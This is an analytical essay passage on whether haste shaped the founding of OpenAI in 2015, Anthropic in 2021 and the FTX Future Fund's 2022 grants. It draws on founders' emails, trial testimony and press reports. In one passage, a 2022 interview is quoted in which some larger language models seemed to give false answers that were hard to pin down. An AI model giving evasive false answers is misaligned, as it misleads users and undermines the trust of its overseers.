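The experiments differ greatly from judging a real board's decisions. Most of the subjects read a short story about strangers and had nothing at stake. Someone who judges OpenAI's directors may have spent weeks reading the documents, which could reduce the bias. They may also have lost money or friends over the affair, which could increase it. Baron and Hershey usually told their subjects the exact odds, but nobody can give exact odds for the founding of a company. They also did not study how people judge their own decisions.

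A study of basketball coaches, cited by Aiyer and colleagues, provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. The coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even when the loss was so narrow that they could learn very little from it. They were professionals judging their own work, with a strong interest in getting it right.

Hindsight bias is also a convenient defence for anyone who made a bad decision, but the average shift Fischhoff found was about 11 points out of 100. If a critic says a disaster was 90% likely from the start, and hindsight added 11 points to that figure, the unbiased estimate would still be close to 80%. People who defend the decision also know the outcome, and they have their own reasons to say that nobody could have foreseen it.

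## What the emails of 2015 show about fear of DeepMind and the founding of OpenAI

Hindsight can't have shaped what OpenAI's founders wrote to one another in 2015. Many of their emails came out through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, and OpenAI released others in 2024 in its own defence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a transcription available on GreaterWrong, arranges them by date. It contains no emails from between late June and late November 2015. The founders also met and phoned one another, so they may have raised points that don't appear in the emails.

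### From the first message to the launch

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Altman was then president of Y Combinator (YC), which invests in start-ups and advises them, and he suggested that YC start a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would get start-up-like pay if the project worked. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

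By 24 June Altman had a plan for seven to ten people to start work in a spare YC building in Mountain View, with safety as "a first-class requirement". He proposed five governors: himself, Musk, Moskovitz, Bill Gates and Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. If it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, the five would decide. Musk answered that night, "Agree on all".

In October Altman asked Musk for money, according to Hayden Field's summary of the exchange in The Verge, *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. Altman suggested that Musk start by committing $100 million, and asked whether he could add $30 million over five years. He hoped to have Gates "locked down" the following week. He also proposed a safety board that would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Musk wanted to discuss governance first, because he didn't want to fund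 something that turned out to be heading in the wrong direction.

Musk was more eager in November. He suggested the name Freemind, to contrast with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", and promised as much of his time as was useful, even at the expense of SpaceX and Tesla. He wrote that if he really believed AI was "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat", he should act on it.

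The lab was still called YC AI and, according to The Verge (2024), was part of YC's nonprofit research division. On 20 November Altman described a board of himself, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, then a leading scientist at Google. The three would elect two outsiders. Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz were no longer part of the plan. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk argued that the lab should be independent of YC, and that paying researchers a nonprofit salary plus YC shares muddied their incentives. He thought an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it was "probably better".

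Two days later Greg Brockman, who became OpenAI's chief technology officer, sent Musk a draft of the announcement. Musk wanted a much bigger funding figure than $100 million, "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He wrote that they should say $1 billion and that he would cover whatever others did not provide.

On 8 December OpenAI's articles of incorporation were filed, and Musk and Altman traded drafts of the announcement's opening paragraph. Musk thought the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent.

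At 11:30 on the morning of 11 December, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was going to make everyone in the new lab "massive counteroffers" the next day. He said DeepMind's people were "literally cornering people at NIPS", the big annual machine learning conference, and he wanted to raise everybody's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes". At 12:15 Altman replied that he just had, and twenty minutes later he said the news would go out at 1:30 Pacific time. If the timestamps are also in Pacific time, OpenAI secured its most important scientist about an hour and a quarter before the announcement.

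The day after the launch, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each and asked them to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

### What the founders said under oath

Musk told the jury on 28 April 2026 that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Page, a co-founder of Google, had predicted in 2015 that AI would bring utopia, and Musk thought Page wasn't taking the risks seriously. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes Musk as saying that Page would have been fine with the end of humanity "so long as artificial intelligence survives". Musk was recalling a private argument with a friend who, he says, stopped speaking to him after Sutskever left Google.

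Musk also testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI at the time, and that "there was no counterbalance", according to The Journal's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman*. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, gave this some support, though Microsoft was a defendant in the lawsuit. He agreed in a September 2025 deposition that Google had been by far the dominant player in machine learning around 2015. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes the exchange.

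Brockman's testimony was more about Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and head. Digitpatrox's *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head*, a copy of a report in The Verge, reports that Brockman called Musk "very consistent and fixated" on Hassabis. He said the first thing he remembered Musk asking at an early dinner with Altman was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" Emails from soon after the founding support his account. On 22 February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that a victory for its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" would be really bad news.

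Altman testified that he didn't think one person should control AGI, but The Mendocino Voice reports this as part of his account of 2017, when he had Musk in mind. Sutskever told the court that he had declined a $6 million annual salary at Google to join OpenAI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). If he remembers the sum correctly, his decision is better evidence of his conviction than anything the founders could say ten years later, because he gave up the money before anyone knew that OpenAI would succeed.

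The testimony and the emails don't always agree. Musk traced OpenAI to his quarrel with Page, but in the transcription Altman proposed the lab, and the emails of 2015 mention Google and DeepMind but not Page. Both accounts could be true, since the quarrel may be why Musk agreed to Altman's proposal.

Musk also told the court that the opposite of Google would be "an open-source nonprofit". In one email of November 2015 he suggested an independent nonprofit, but on 20 November he leaned towards an ordinary company, and OpenAI's lawyers questioned him about that. So the emails don't support the idea that he was firmly committed to either structure from the start.

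A smaller dispute concerned who recruited Sutskever. Musk claimed a central part in it. Brockman testified, according to the San Francisco Bay Area news site Local News Matters, that he had several conversations with Sutskever, who kept committing and then wavering, and that he got the final yes by text message as the announcement deadline approached. On launch day Musk asked Altman whether Sutskever was in, so Musk can't have obtained the final yes himself, though he may well have done a lot of the earlier persuading.

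Both sides had reasons to talk about safety in court. Musk argued that OpenAI had betrayed a charitable mission, so he had to show that the mission was sincere. OpenAI had to present its later search for investors as a way to serve that mission. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk ultimately cared about beating Google. In cross-examination, Savitt suggested that Musk's worries grew whenever someone else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*.

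The same doubt applies, more weakly, to the emails. Altman's first message was in effect a pitch to Musk, a very rich man who, by his own account, talked about the dangers of AI to "anyone and everyone". Someone who wanted Musk's money and cared nothing about safety might have written much the same message. Musk had less reason to pretend, because he was the one being asked for money. In December 2016 he was still writing about his fear of DeepMind to colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company.

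### Was 200 days too short?

OpenAI launched 200 days after Altman's first message. Few organisations are similar enough to show whether that was quick, but the parts of the process are easier to judge separately. The founders had more than six months to consider whether a new lab was a good idea, but spent much less time on the details. Altman and Musk disagreed about the legal form three weeks before the launch, and the sum they would announce grew tenfold in a single email 19 days before the launch. The answer to the first of the four questions is therefore yes for the last few weeks and probably no for the decision as a whole.

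No 2015 email in the transcription shows anyone skipping a step because AI was coming soon, which would be the best evidence that beliefs about AI timelines caused the rush at the end. The closest is Musk's phrase "near-term existential threat", which he wrote to explain why he would spend more time on the project. Musk had short timelines, at least by February 2016, when he guessed that the chance of DeepMind creating human-like AI within two or three years might not pass 50% but would likely pass 10%. Sutskever replied the same morning that nobody could build such a system yet because "we lack key ideas".

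Fear that DeepMind would win the race appears in the emails from the first day. It explains why the founders wanted a lab, but Altman's message of 25 May sets no deadline, and a rival that might win in twenty years gave them little reason to launch on a particular Friday. The time pressure in the December emails came from recruiting. DeepMind was about to bid for the staff, Sutskever was wavering, and the founders wanted commitments before he or anyone else could change their minds. This was tactical haste, much like that of the charity founder who hurried to beat a bank's offer.

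It remains unclear why they chose 11 December. Brockman's testimony implies that they had a date in mind before Sutskever agreed, so the news of DeepMind's counteroffers probably didn't determine it. They may have timed the launch to the conference to attract researchers, but this is a guess. The contest for recruits also can't be separated entirely from the fear of losing the race to DeepMind. Musk, who wanted the recruits because he feared DeepMind, wrote in February 2016 that they would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind".

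### What more time might have revealed

If the founders had waited, the most likely thing they would have learned is an objection to their plan to share research openly. Six days after the launch, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published one, *Should AI Be Open?*, on his blog, Slate Star Codex. On 2 January 2016 Musk received an email that linked to the essay and warned that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous". The transcription leaves out the sender's name, but the report that Digitpatrox copied identifies him as Hassabis.

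The founders did hear the objection, a few weeks late. Musk forwarded it to his colleagues at 8:18 in the morning, and Sutskever replied 48 minutes later. He accepted that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and said it was "totally OK to not share the science" in the end. But he thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for now, at least for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

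The founders might have listened more carefully if they had not already committed themselves in public. Hassabis was also especially unlikely to persuade them, since he ran the lab they feared. But the exchange suggests that another month would not have changed their minds about openness.

The emails of 2015 also contain no discussion of whether a new competitor would make DeepMind go faster. Altman argued that somebody would build powerful AI whatever he did. Even if that is true, one more lab could change the date or make some people less careful. The founders had 200 days to ask about this. If they never did, it is more likely that they took the answer for granted than that they were short of time. A small group who all distrusted Google could easily do that, and insularity would explain it at least as well as urgency.

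### Where the later troubles came from

OpenAI's founders fell out over its structure within two years, and then over who would control it. Most of the money they had announced never came.

The structure failed largely because of the cost of computing. According to *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), OpenAI realized in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars. OpenAI is a party to the dispute and gains from this version, but the emails support it. In February 2016 Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk that massive clusters of computers were worth having but mattered less than good ideas. In June 2017 he wrote that it had only recently become possible to combine hundreds of processors in one big experiment, and that OpenAI needed ten times as many within a month or two. In July he wrote that OpenAI would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially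 every year, though he believed that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build AGI. If Sutskever didn't foresee this need in early 2016, a longer discussion in 2015 would probably not have revealed it.

Musk's objection of 20 November 2015 was about incentives, not the price of computers, though it can look like a warning that the others ignored. According to a text message from Brockman, Musk said in July 2017 that a nonprofit had definitely been right early on but might not be right any more.

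If urgency shaped any of OpenAI's early decisions, it was probably these later ones. That July Sutskever wrote that in as little as four years there could be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm, and that finding that algorithm would take two to four years more. He asked for more than eight times as many graphics processors "ASAP". His timelines had apparently shortened and he was pressing to move faster, as we would expect if urgency was driving him. But he had also just learned that bigger experiments worked better, a good reason to buy processors even for someone who expected AGI in 2060.

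The founders themselves caused the trouble over control. A share split proposed in September 2017 would have given Musk 51.2% and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk had first wanted 90%. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis would create "an AGI dictatorship", and that it was therefore a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator. Musk replied that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay.

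The founders should arguably have agreed on who would prevail in a dispute before they launched OpenAI, since Musk had called governance critical in October 2015. But a nonprofit had no shares to divide, so the question of who would own most of them didn't arise until they planned a company. They then negotiated for about six weeks and failed to agree.

Haste is a more plausible explanation for the trouble over money. Musk promised to cover the rest of the billion in a line of an email, and a few more weeks might have turned that promise into signed pledges. On 25 February 2016, only eleven weeks after the announcement, Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years, according to Tech Emails, an archive of messages from lawsuits. Fortune (2024) reported OpenAI's own count, in which Musk gave the nonprofit under $45 million and other donors gave over $90 million. The total is about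 $135 million, less than a seventh of the sum announced. Musk put his share at roughly $38 million, Bloomberg Government reports.

Even here, haste is only part of the explanation. Musk chose the $1 billion figure because a smaller one would look weak next to Google's spending, so it was meant to attract recruits from the start. He stopped his quarterly payments of $5 million in 2017, during the quarrel over control. A signed pledge might have obliged him to keep paying, but he might not have agreed to sign one.

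### Did OpenAI start the race it feared?

Some of the evidence that OpenAI made things worse comes from people who helped to build it. In April 2016 Musk told Nvidia's chief executive that OpenAI aimed to develop safe AGI, "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, wrote in January 2018 that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google but kept publishing its research, it might be "making things worse" by helping Google for free. There was already at least one example, as Sutskever had reported in July 2017 that DeepMind used an OpenAI algorithm directly in its work on teaching simulated bodies to run and jump.

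OpenAI also produced competitors. Former employees founded Anthropic, and Musk started xAI in 2023. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who testified as Musk's expert witness, said that until someone solves the problem of making AI safe, "each company feels that it needs to be in this race".

The opposite verdict, that Google would have had a "monopoly" without OpenAI, seems too strong. Nadella's testimony supports the claim that Google was ahead, and Sutskever estimated in 2017 that Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups, had around 100,000 graphics processors, against 15,000 to 20,000 at Facebook's lab and 600 at OpenAI. Even so, Google would have had other competitors, though perhaps none that cared as much about safety as OpenAI. In February 2016, Brockman reported that Facebook had verbally offered one researcher about $1.25 million a year, and that Apple, "a bit desperate",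 was offering people $550,000 in cash.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows what the two sides would need to agree on. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if Google builds AGI without a serious rival, 25% if Google builds it first while racing OpenAI, and 10% if OpenAI gets there first. Let *c* be the chance that OpenAI gets there first. With OpenAI in the race, the risk is

10*c* + 25(1 − *c*) = 25 − 15*c* per cent.

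Founding OpenAI reduces the risk only if *c* is above one third. In December 2018 Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at 0% without dramatic changes. If he had been right, founding it would only have added to the danger. Racing might also make OpenAI careless. If its own risk rises from 10% to 20%, the total becomes 25 − 5*c*, and founding it doesn't reduce the risk at any value of *c* below one.

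The emails are good evidence about one part of this calculation, because they show that the founders thought a Google victory would be dangerous. They can't establish the difference between 20% and 25%, which depends on what Google would have done without OpenAI, and nobody who wrote the emails could have observed that. DeepMind's counteroffers of December 2015 show that it would fight for staff, but they are very little evidence of whether it also hurried its research or cut back on safety. Google's records from the following years might help, but Google wasn't a defendant in Musk's lawsuit.

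## What Anthropic's founders and others say about why it was started in 2021

OpenAI's founders left an archive of emails, but the evidence on Anthropic's founding is mostly the recollections of people who fell out with one another and whose companies now compete. Reporters have also quoted a few lines from Dario Amodei's private notes.

### From GPT-3 to the first investors

In May 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, then the most powerful language model. Soon afterwards it launched its first commercial product, a service that let other companies build on its models. Amodei, the vice-president of research, had helped create GPT-3. Staff learned at a meeting in December that he was leaving, and OpenAI (2020) announced it publicly on the 29th. He and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research".

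Seven people moved over together at the beginning of 2021, Daniela Amodei recalled in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022). Most people couldn't get a Covid vaccine yet, so the founders met in backyards, masked and six feet apart. On 28 May 2021, 150 days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported raising $124 million. The investors included Tallinn, Moskovitz, James McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Dario Amodei said the company expected to concentrate on research "in the immediate term". Its second round raised $580 million.

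### The founders' early account

In the 2022 interview, the Amodeis called Anthropic a "focused research bet" on "scaling plus safety", where scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Dario said the group had been making this bet inside OpenAI and came to want an organisation that could make all its strategic decisions with the bet in mind. When the host asked why they had started the company, neither criticised OpenAI or mentioned a deadline.

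Dario called scaling the core ingredient, but he thought making language models bigger was unlikely to be enough to produce AGI and expected researchers to need other ingredients. A model trained on the internet learns about chess mostly from amateurs. It also learns to predict every word equally well, though the value of a ten-page document may depend on two or three sentences. Belief in scaling can easily become a belief that dangerous AI is near, because if bigger models keep getting more capable, somebody only has to pay for them. Dario's view of the technology was ambitious, but it didn't include a date for when AGI would arrive.

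He also gave a reason for the timing that has little to do with urgency. He said that models with some of the properties that worried him had existed only for the last couple of years. One of these properties was that abilities could appear suddenly as models grew. A model with five billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, always failed to add three-digit numbers. One with a hundred billion got the answer right 70 or 80% of the time, even though models' general ability to predict text had improved smoothly with size. He thought researchers could study such jumps to prepare for more dangerous ones. Someone who believed this had a good reason to start a safety laboratory in 2021 rather than 2016, even if he didn't expect AGI until 2070.

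By July 2023 the account had changed a little. In Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Amodei again named scaling and safety, but added that the people who left "really trusted each other". He also said they had been among the first to believe that more computing power would keep improving models, with "almost no end to this". This claim mostly holds up despite the risk of hindsight bias, because Anthropic's funding announcement of May 2021 already listed research on scaling laws among the team's earlier work. Amodei also told the 2023 audience that the gravest dangers were "not going to happen tomorrow".

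His later interviews focus more on how soon advanced AI might arrive. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he extrapolated from models at the level of a high school student to undergraduate and then PhD level, one step a year. But he was describing progress made after Anthropic was founded, which doesn't show what he expected in 2020. The Information's account comes closest to the urgency explanation. It says the siblings left over how to run an AI start-up "given the pace of the technology's advances and its potential risks", but this is a one-sentence summary written about five years later.

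### Distrust of Altman

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* puts much more weight on Altman's conduct. Hao writes that Amodei and his co-founders disagreed with OpenAI's other executives about how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilization. Amodei took it very seriously, so he saw Altman's habit of telling people what they wanted to hear as a danger to humanity, while others might have seen it as normal behaviour for an executive. He also thought Altman hadn't been open about OpenAI's deal with Microsoft.

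An April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, gives details of that deal. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to keep the "merge-and-assist" clause, OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival and help it if it came close to AGI first. Altman agreed, but in June 2019, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger, which would have made the promise worth very little.

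The same investigation drew on Amodei's private notes. According to Tech Brew, he wrote in one of them that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". These notes are better evidence of his distrust than anything he could tell an interviewer today, because he didn't write them to promote Anthropic. They are still one side's record of a quarrel, and the public has seen only what the reporters chose to quote. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) repeats the reporters' careful phrase, "alleged deceptions and manipulations".

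Some people who stayed at OpenAI came to share the distrust. Fortune (2025) reports that Sutskever and Mira Murati, the company's chief technology officer in 2023, both questioned whether Altman should lead it to AGI. So Anthropic's founders, who run a competing company, probably didn't invent the complaint.

### The fight over who ran research

Keach Hagey's Wall Street Journal report *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI* (2026) describes a long struggle over power and credit. She interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and people close to the companies' leaders, most of whom she doesn't name.

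By her account, the tension began in 2016 with a debate at the San Francisco group house where the Amodeis lived, before Dario joined OpenAI. In 2017 Musk had Brockman and Sutskever list what each employee had contributed, and 10% to 20% of the 60 staff lost their jobs. Dario Amodei thought this needlessly cruel. That autumn Brockman raised the idea of selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei considered this close to treason and thought about quitting.

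After Musk left in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Altman promised, but Amodei then learned that Altman had also told those two they could fire him if he did a bad job. Later Brockman wanted to join the work on language models, which Daniela was leading with the researcher Alec Radford. She offered to step down rather than let him in, and Altman and Brockman gave way. There were also quarrels over credit, for example when Amodei found out he'd been left out of a meeting with Barack Obama.

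In November 2019, five months after discovering Microsoft's veto, Amodei became vice-president of research at his own request, reporting directly to Altman. He left thirteen months later. The Microsoft deal may have destroyed his trust, but it can't by itself explain why he left when he did.

Relations got worse within months of the promotion. In a meeting that ended in shouting, Altman accused the siblings of encouraging colleagues to send the board bad reports about him. Altman has since said that he accused them only of "political behavior". In March 2020 he asked the executives to review one another. Brockman accused Daniela of abusing her power, and she rebutted him point by point. Towards the end of the year, as a group formed around Dario to start a company, Altman went to his house to ask him to stay. Dario said that to stay he would have to report directly to the board, and that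 he could not work with Brockman.

Sutskever gave a similar account of these demands in an October 2025 deposition, when OpenAI's lawyer asked him about a memo he had written for the company's independent directors two years earlier. In it, he wrote that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. Sutskever testified that he didn't have "precise enough knowledge" of the conditions, but his overall sense was that they were unfair and Altman should have refused them outright.

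His opinion about fairness is weak evidence. He hadn't seen the terms in detail, and he stood to lose a good deal from them, because he and Amodei had been setting the direction of research together. He also still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, and had opposed a merger with Anthropic when the two companies briefly discussed one in November 2023. But he and Hagey's sources agree that Amodei wanted more authority and wanted Brockman out of his way. None of them can say how much Amodei wanted authority for its own sake and how much because he thought the research was unsafe in other hands, since both motives would have led him to make the same demands.

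### Products, and a polite goodbye

The dispute over commercial direction has the strongest evidence from 2020, because OpenAI announced that year that the new project would do less product work. Hagey reports that in his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo contrasting "market" companies, which do good by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which do safety research and address the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

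So he objected to the proportion of commercial work, but was never against selling things. By 2023 Anthropic had business customers and was raising billions from Amazon and Google, and by March 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Little in this later history suggests that its founders had left OpenAI to do less business. That doesn't prove the memo was insincere, because large models are expensive, and the cost of computing had already pushed OpenAI towards investors.

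The founders' tone towards OpenAI changed even more. In December 2020 Amodei thanked Altman in front of the staff, said he was proud of their work together, and said both groups shared the goal of safe AGI. According to Hagey, Amodei has in recent months compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies, and Anthropic has a brand strategy known internally as the "healthy alternative". Hao writes that the company came to emphasize the contrast between a reckless OpenAI and a principled Anthropic.

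Neither tone reliably shows what he felt in the autumn of 2020. The first speech came while the founders were arranging their exit, with Daniela leading the negotiations, and they had good reason to be gracious. By the time of the later remarks, his company was competing with OpenAI for customers.

Interested parties' recollections can still establish a fair amount, especially where people on opposite sides describe the same event or someone admits something that hurts his own case. They are much less useful for ranking motives, because people who leave a job for several reasons can honestly remember the one that later mattered most.

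Brockman's memory of the group-house debate in early 2016 shows how this can happen. He argued that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers should tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, who was then engaged to Daniela, thought it might be unwise to broadcast the boldest predictions, and Dario wanted to tell the government first. Years later, Brockman came to see this disagreement as a core difference between the philosophies of OpenAI and Anthropic. He may be right, but Amodei joined OpenAI a few months after the conversation, so the disagreement can't have seemed like much of an obstacle to him then.

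### Did urgency set the date?

It is unclear whether the founders decided quickly. The group formed towards the end of 2020 and left within weeks of Amodei's memo, which looks fast. But he had thought about quitting three years earlier, and he had plenty of time to reconsider it during the quarrels. None of these accounts mentions a step that the founders skipped. The accounts therefore don't clearly support the urgency explanation on the first of the four questions, whether the process was short.

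The date of the departures does not favour either explanation, a belief in short timelines or conflict among the executives. The departures came seven months after GPT-3, which was strong evidence for scaling, and this fits a belief in short timelines reasonably well. But they also came nine months after the executives' hostile reviews of one another.

Amodei's terms for staying are more informative. If he had been leaving because he thought dangerous AI was a few years away, he would probably have asked for safety measures, such as more safety staff or a slower schedule. Hagey and Sutskever describe terms about whom he would answer to and work with. He may have seen control of research as the best way to make it safe, and he had bargained over safety directly during the Microsoft deal. Still, the struggle over research explains his terms more easily than urgency does.

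That struggle explains the Amodeis' departure better than it explains the others'. At least nine other employees joined them, and few of those can have left because of the Amodeis' quarrel with Brockman. Many had worked together for years, at Google as well as OpenAI, so they may have shared the founders' research plan or followed people they trusted. The circle was small. The Amodeis had lived with Karnofsky, who married Daniela and sat on OpenAI's board. He also led Open Philanthropy, whose main backer, Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic's first round. Such close ties could help explain how the founders found colleagues and money within five months. Some critics complained in 2026 that the wider movement had come to rely too heavily on Anthropic.

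More time would probably not have kept the group at OpenAI. Altman had already made two agreements to keep Amodei, in early 2018 and November 2019. The first conflicted with another promise, and the second lasted a few months. A third might have delayed the split until 2021 or 2022, but nothing in these accounts suggests it would have lasted.

Urgency may also have mattered as a premise of the whole plan, if the founders thought that scaling would produce dangerous systems within a decade or two. The same seven people would probably have kept that belief even if they had deliberated longer.

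### Was it a mistake to found the company?

Starting Anthropic could have been a mistake even if nobody hurried. The main charge against Anthropic, as against OpenAI, is that it sped up the AI race.

In a 2023 forum exchange, one commenter tried to estimate how much Anthropic had sped up AI development. He guessed that over about nine months, Anthropic's existence had led to two significant product features that would not otherwise have appeared and had brought powerful AI three to five months closer. He based most of this guess on his belief that OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because it was worried about Anthropic. He thought OpenAI could otherwise have relied on its lead, since Google had not yet been a serious competitor. He cited no OpenAI documents and called his own figures vague.

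The commenter was replying to a writer who had suggested that a successful, careful AI laboratory might reduce the danger. The writer answered that releasing a product some months early doesn't bring transformative AI forward by the same amount. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, its researchers would have kept working, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it came out. Politicians would also have started paying attention later. The commenter thought an early release brings transformative AI forward by more than those months, because each product attracts money and talent that speed up the next.

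Some invented figures show how much depends on this. Suppose competition from Anthropic brought OpenAI's products forward by four months, and each month of lost preparation adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Let *k* be the number of months by which powerful AI comes sooner for each month that products come sooner. The added risk is

4 × *k* × 0.2 = 0.8*k* percentage points.

If *k* is 1.5, as the commenter's argument might suggest, Anthropic has to reduce the risk by more than 1.2 points in other ways to be worth having. If *k* is 0.25, the reduction only has to exceed 0.2 points. The two of them could agree completely about why OpenAI released ChatGPT when it did and still disagree about whether Anthropic is worth having.

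The writer also admitted, awkwardly for Anthropic's defenders, that in mid-2022 he had been much more negative about the idea of a careful laboratory because he feared this kind of acceleration. He worried less once ChatGPT was out, because there was less left to speed up. By that reasoning, the objection was stronger in 2021, when the founders made their decision, than when people later argued about it.

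Anthropic says it builds powerful models because safety researchers need them for their work. Its founders gave this reason in 2022, when the Future of Life Institute's host asked about the AI race. Daniela Amodei said that models of different sizes have different safety problems. A small model asked the same question repeatedly may ramble incoherently, she said, while some larger ones seemed to have learned to give false answers that were hard to pin down. Dario Amodei said Anthropic should therefore build large models "reasonably close to state of the art", but shouldn't race ahead, build far bigger models than other laboratories or stir up excitement about them.

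This is a decent argument for doing safety research on large models, though Dario accepted that academics could do some of the work without them. It is a weaker argument for founding Anthropic, because in 2020 its founders already worked at the laboratory with the most powerful language model, and some of them had built it. To justify leaving, they also need to show that they couldn't have done the work properly at OpenAI. That case depends on the distrust of Altman and the fight over research, both of which they left out of their early interviews.

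It is also difficult to stay close to the front of a race without affecting it. By July 2023 Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, could take in about 75,000 words at once, about the length of a short book, and Amodei was showing the feature to an audience of business people. The forum commenter had already said that OpenAI would have to answer this feature with "something very impressive".

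## What the FTX Future Fund's records show about its 2022 grants

The FTX Future Fund made hundreds of grant decisions in 2022 and published figures about them, so a critic can look up how fast it decided. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, by comparison, each made one larger decision and explained it afterwards.

The FTX Future Fund opened on 28 February 2022 with a team of four. Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, ran it with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism. In its launch announcement, the fund said it planned to give away at least $100 million that year and could in principle give away $1 billion. It was especially keen on projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

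### Three ways of giving money away

The open call was open to anyone until 21 March and drew more than 1,700 applications. The regranting programme gave more than 100 people budgets ranging from $100,000 to a few million dollars. They sent their choices to the staff, who checked mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community. The staff also made grants on their own initiative, including $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, another grantmaker, and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups.

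In June the FTX Future Fund (2022) published these figures, from which the averages follow:

| Stream | Grants and investments | Total | Average | Usual time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 | 72 hours |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | $380,000 | about two weeks |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | not published |

The 72-hour reviews covered less than a quarter of the money. More than half went to staff-led grants, and the fund didn't say how long those took. Although the process was short for most of the grants, outsiders can't tell whether it was short for most of the money.

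The fund took more than two weeks to decide on about 12% of the open-call applications, because they were complex, involved larger sums, arrived close to the deadline or came from fields the team didn't know well.

The public records have gaps. In May 2022 Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the research group Rethink Priorities, pointed out that the fund hadn't disclosed many of its grants. Later, a commenter on the fund's launch announcement asked why a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship was no longer on the fund's website, where it had been listed on 31 August.

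### What set the pace

The fund's main aim for 2022 was to run "bold and decisive tests of new funding models", and its launch announcement said that making it fast and easy to get money would make the tests more decisive. Presumably the team reasoned that if good projects didn't appear even then, it needed a different approach. It chose methods that it could test quickly and with little of its own time. According to FTX Future Fund's *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022), regrantors were to spend their budgets in about six months, so at least one deadline came from the experiment's timetable.

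Haste may have spoiled part of that experiment by making the fund more insular than it wanted to be. The fund had hoped that technology entrepreneurs from outside the movement would start new projects, but most of the interesting applications came from effective altruists or people already working in the fund's areas. It recorded this result as worse than expected. A short application window favours people who already have a plan and know the right people. One commenter asked whether three weeks was long enough for someone with a full-time job and no ties to the movement to work out a fundable idea. Another, who followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter, heard of the fund only in mid-April, after the call had closed.

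Abundant money also explains much of the fund's speed. Fortune (2022) reported that Bankman-Fried had committed to gradually giving away his whole fortune, once estimated at more than $22 billion. The fund committed $132 million in its first three and a half months, or roughly $450 million a year. At that rate, giving away $22 billion would have taken almost 50 years. If the money had been real, even a patient donor could reasonably have asked the team to speed up.

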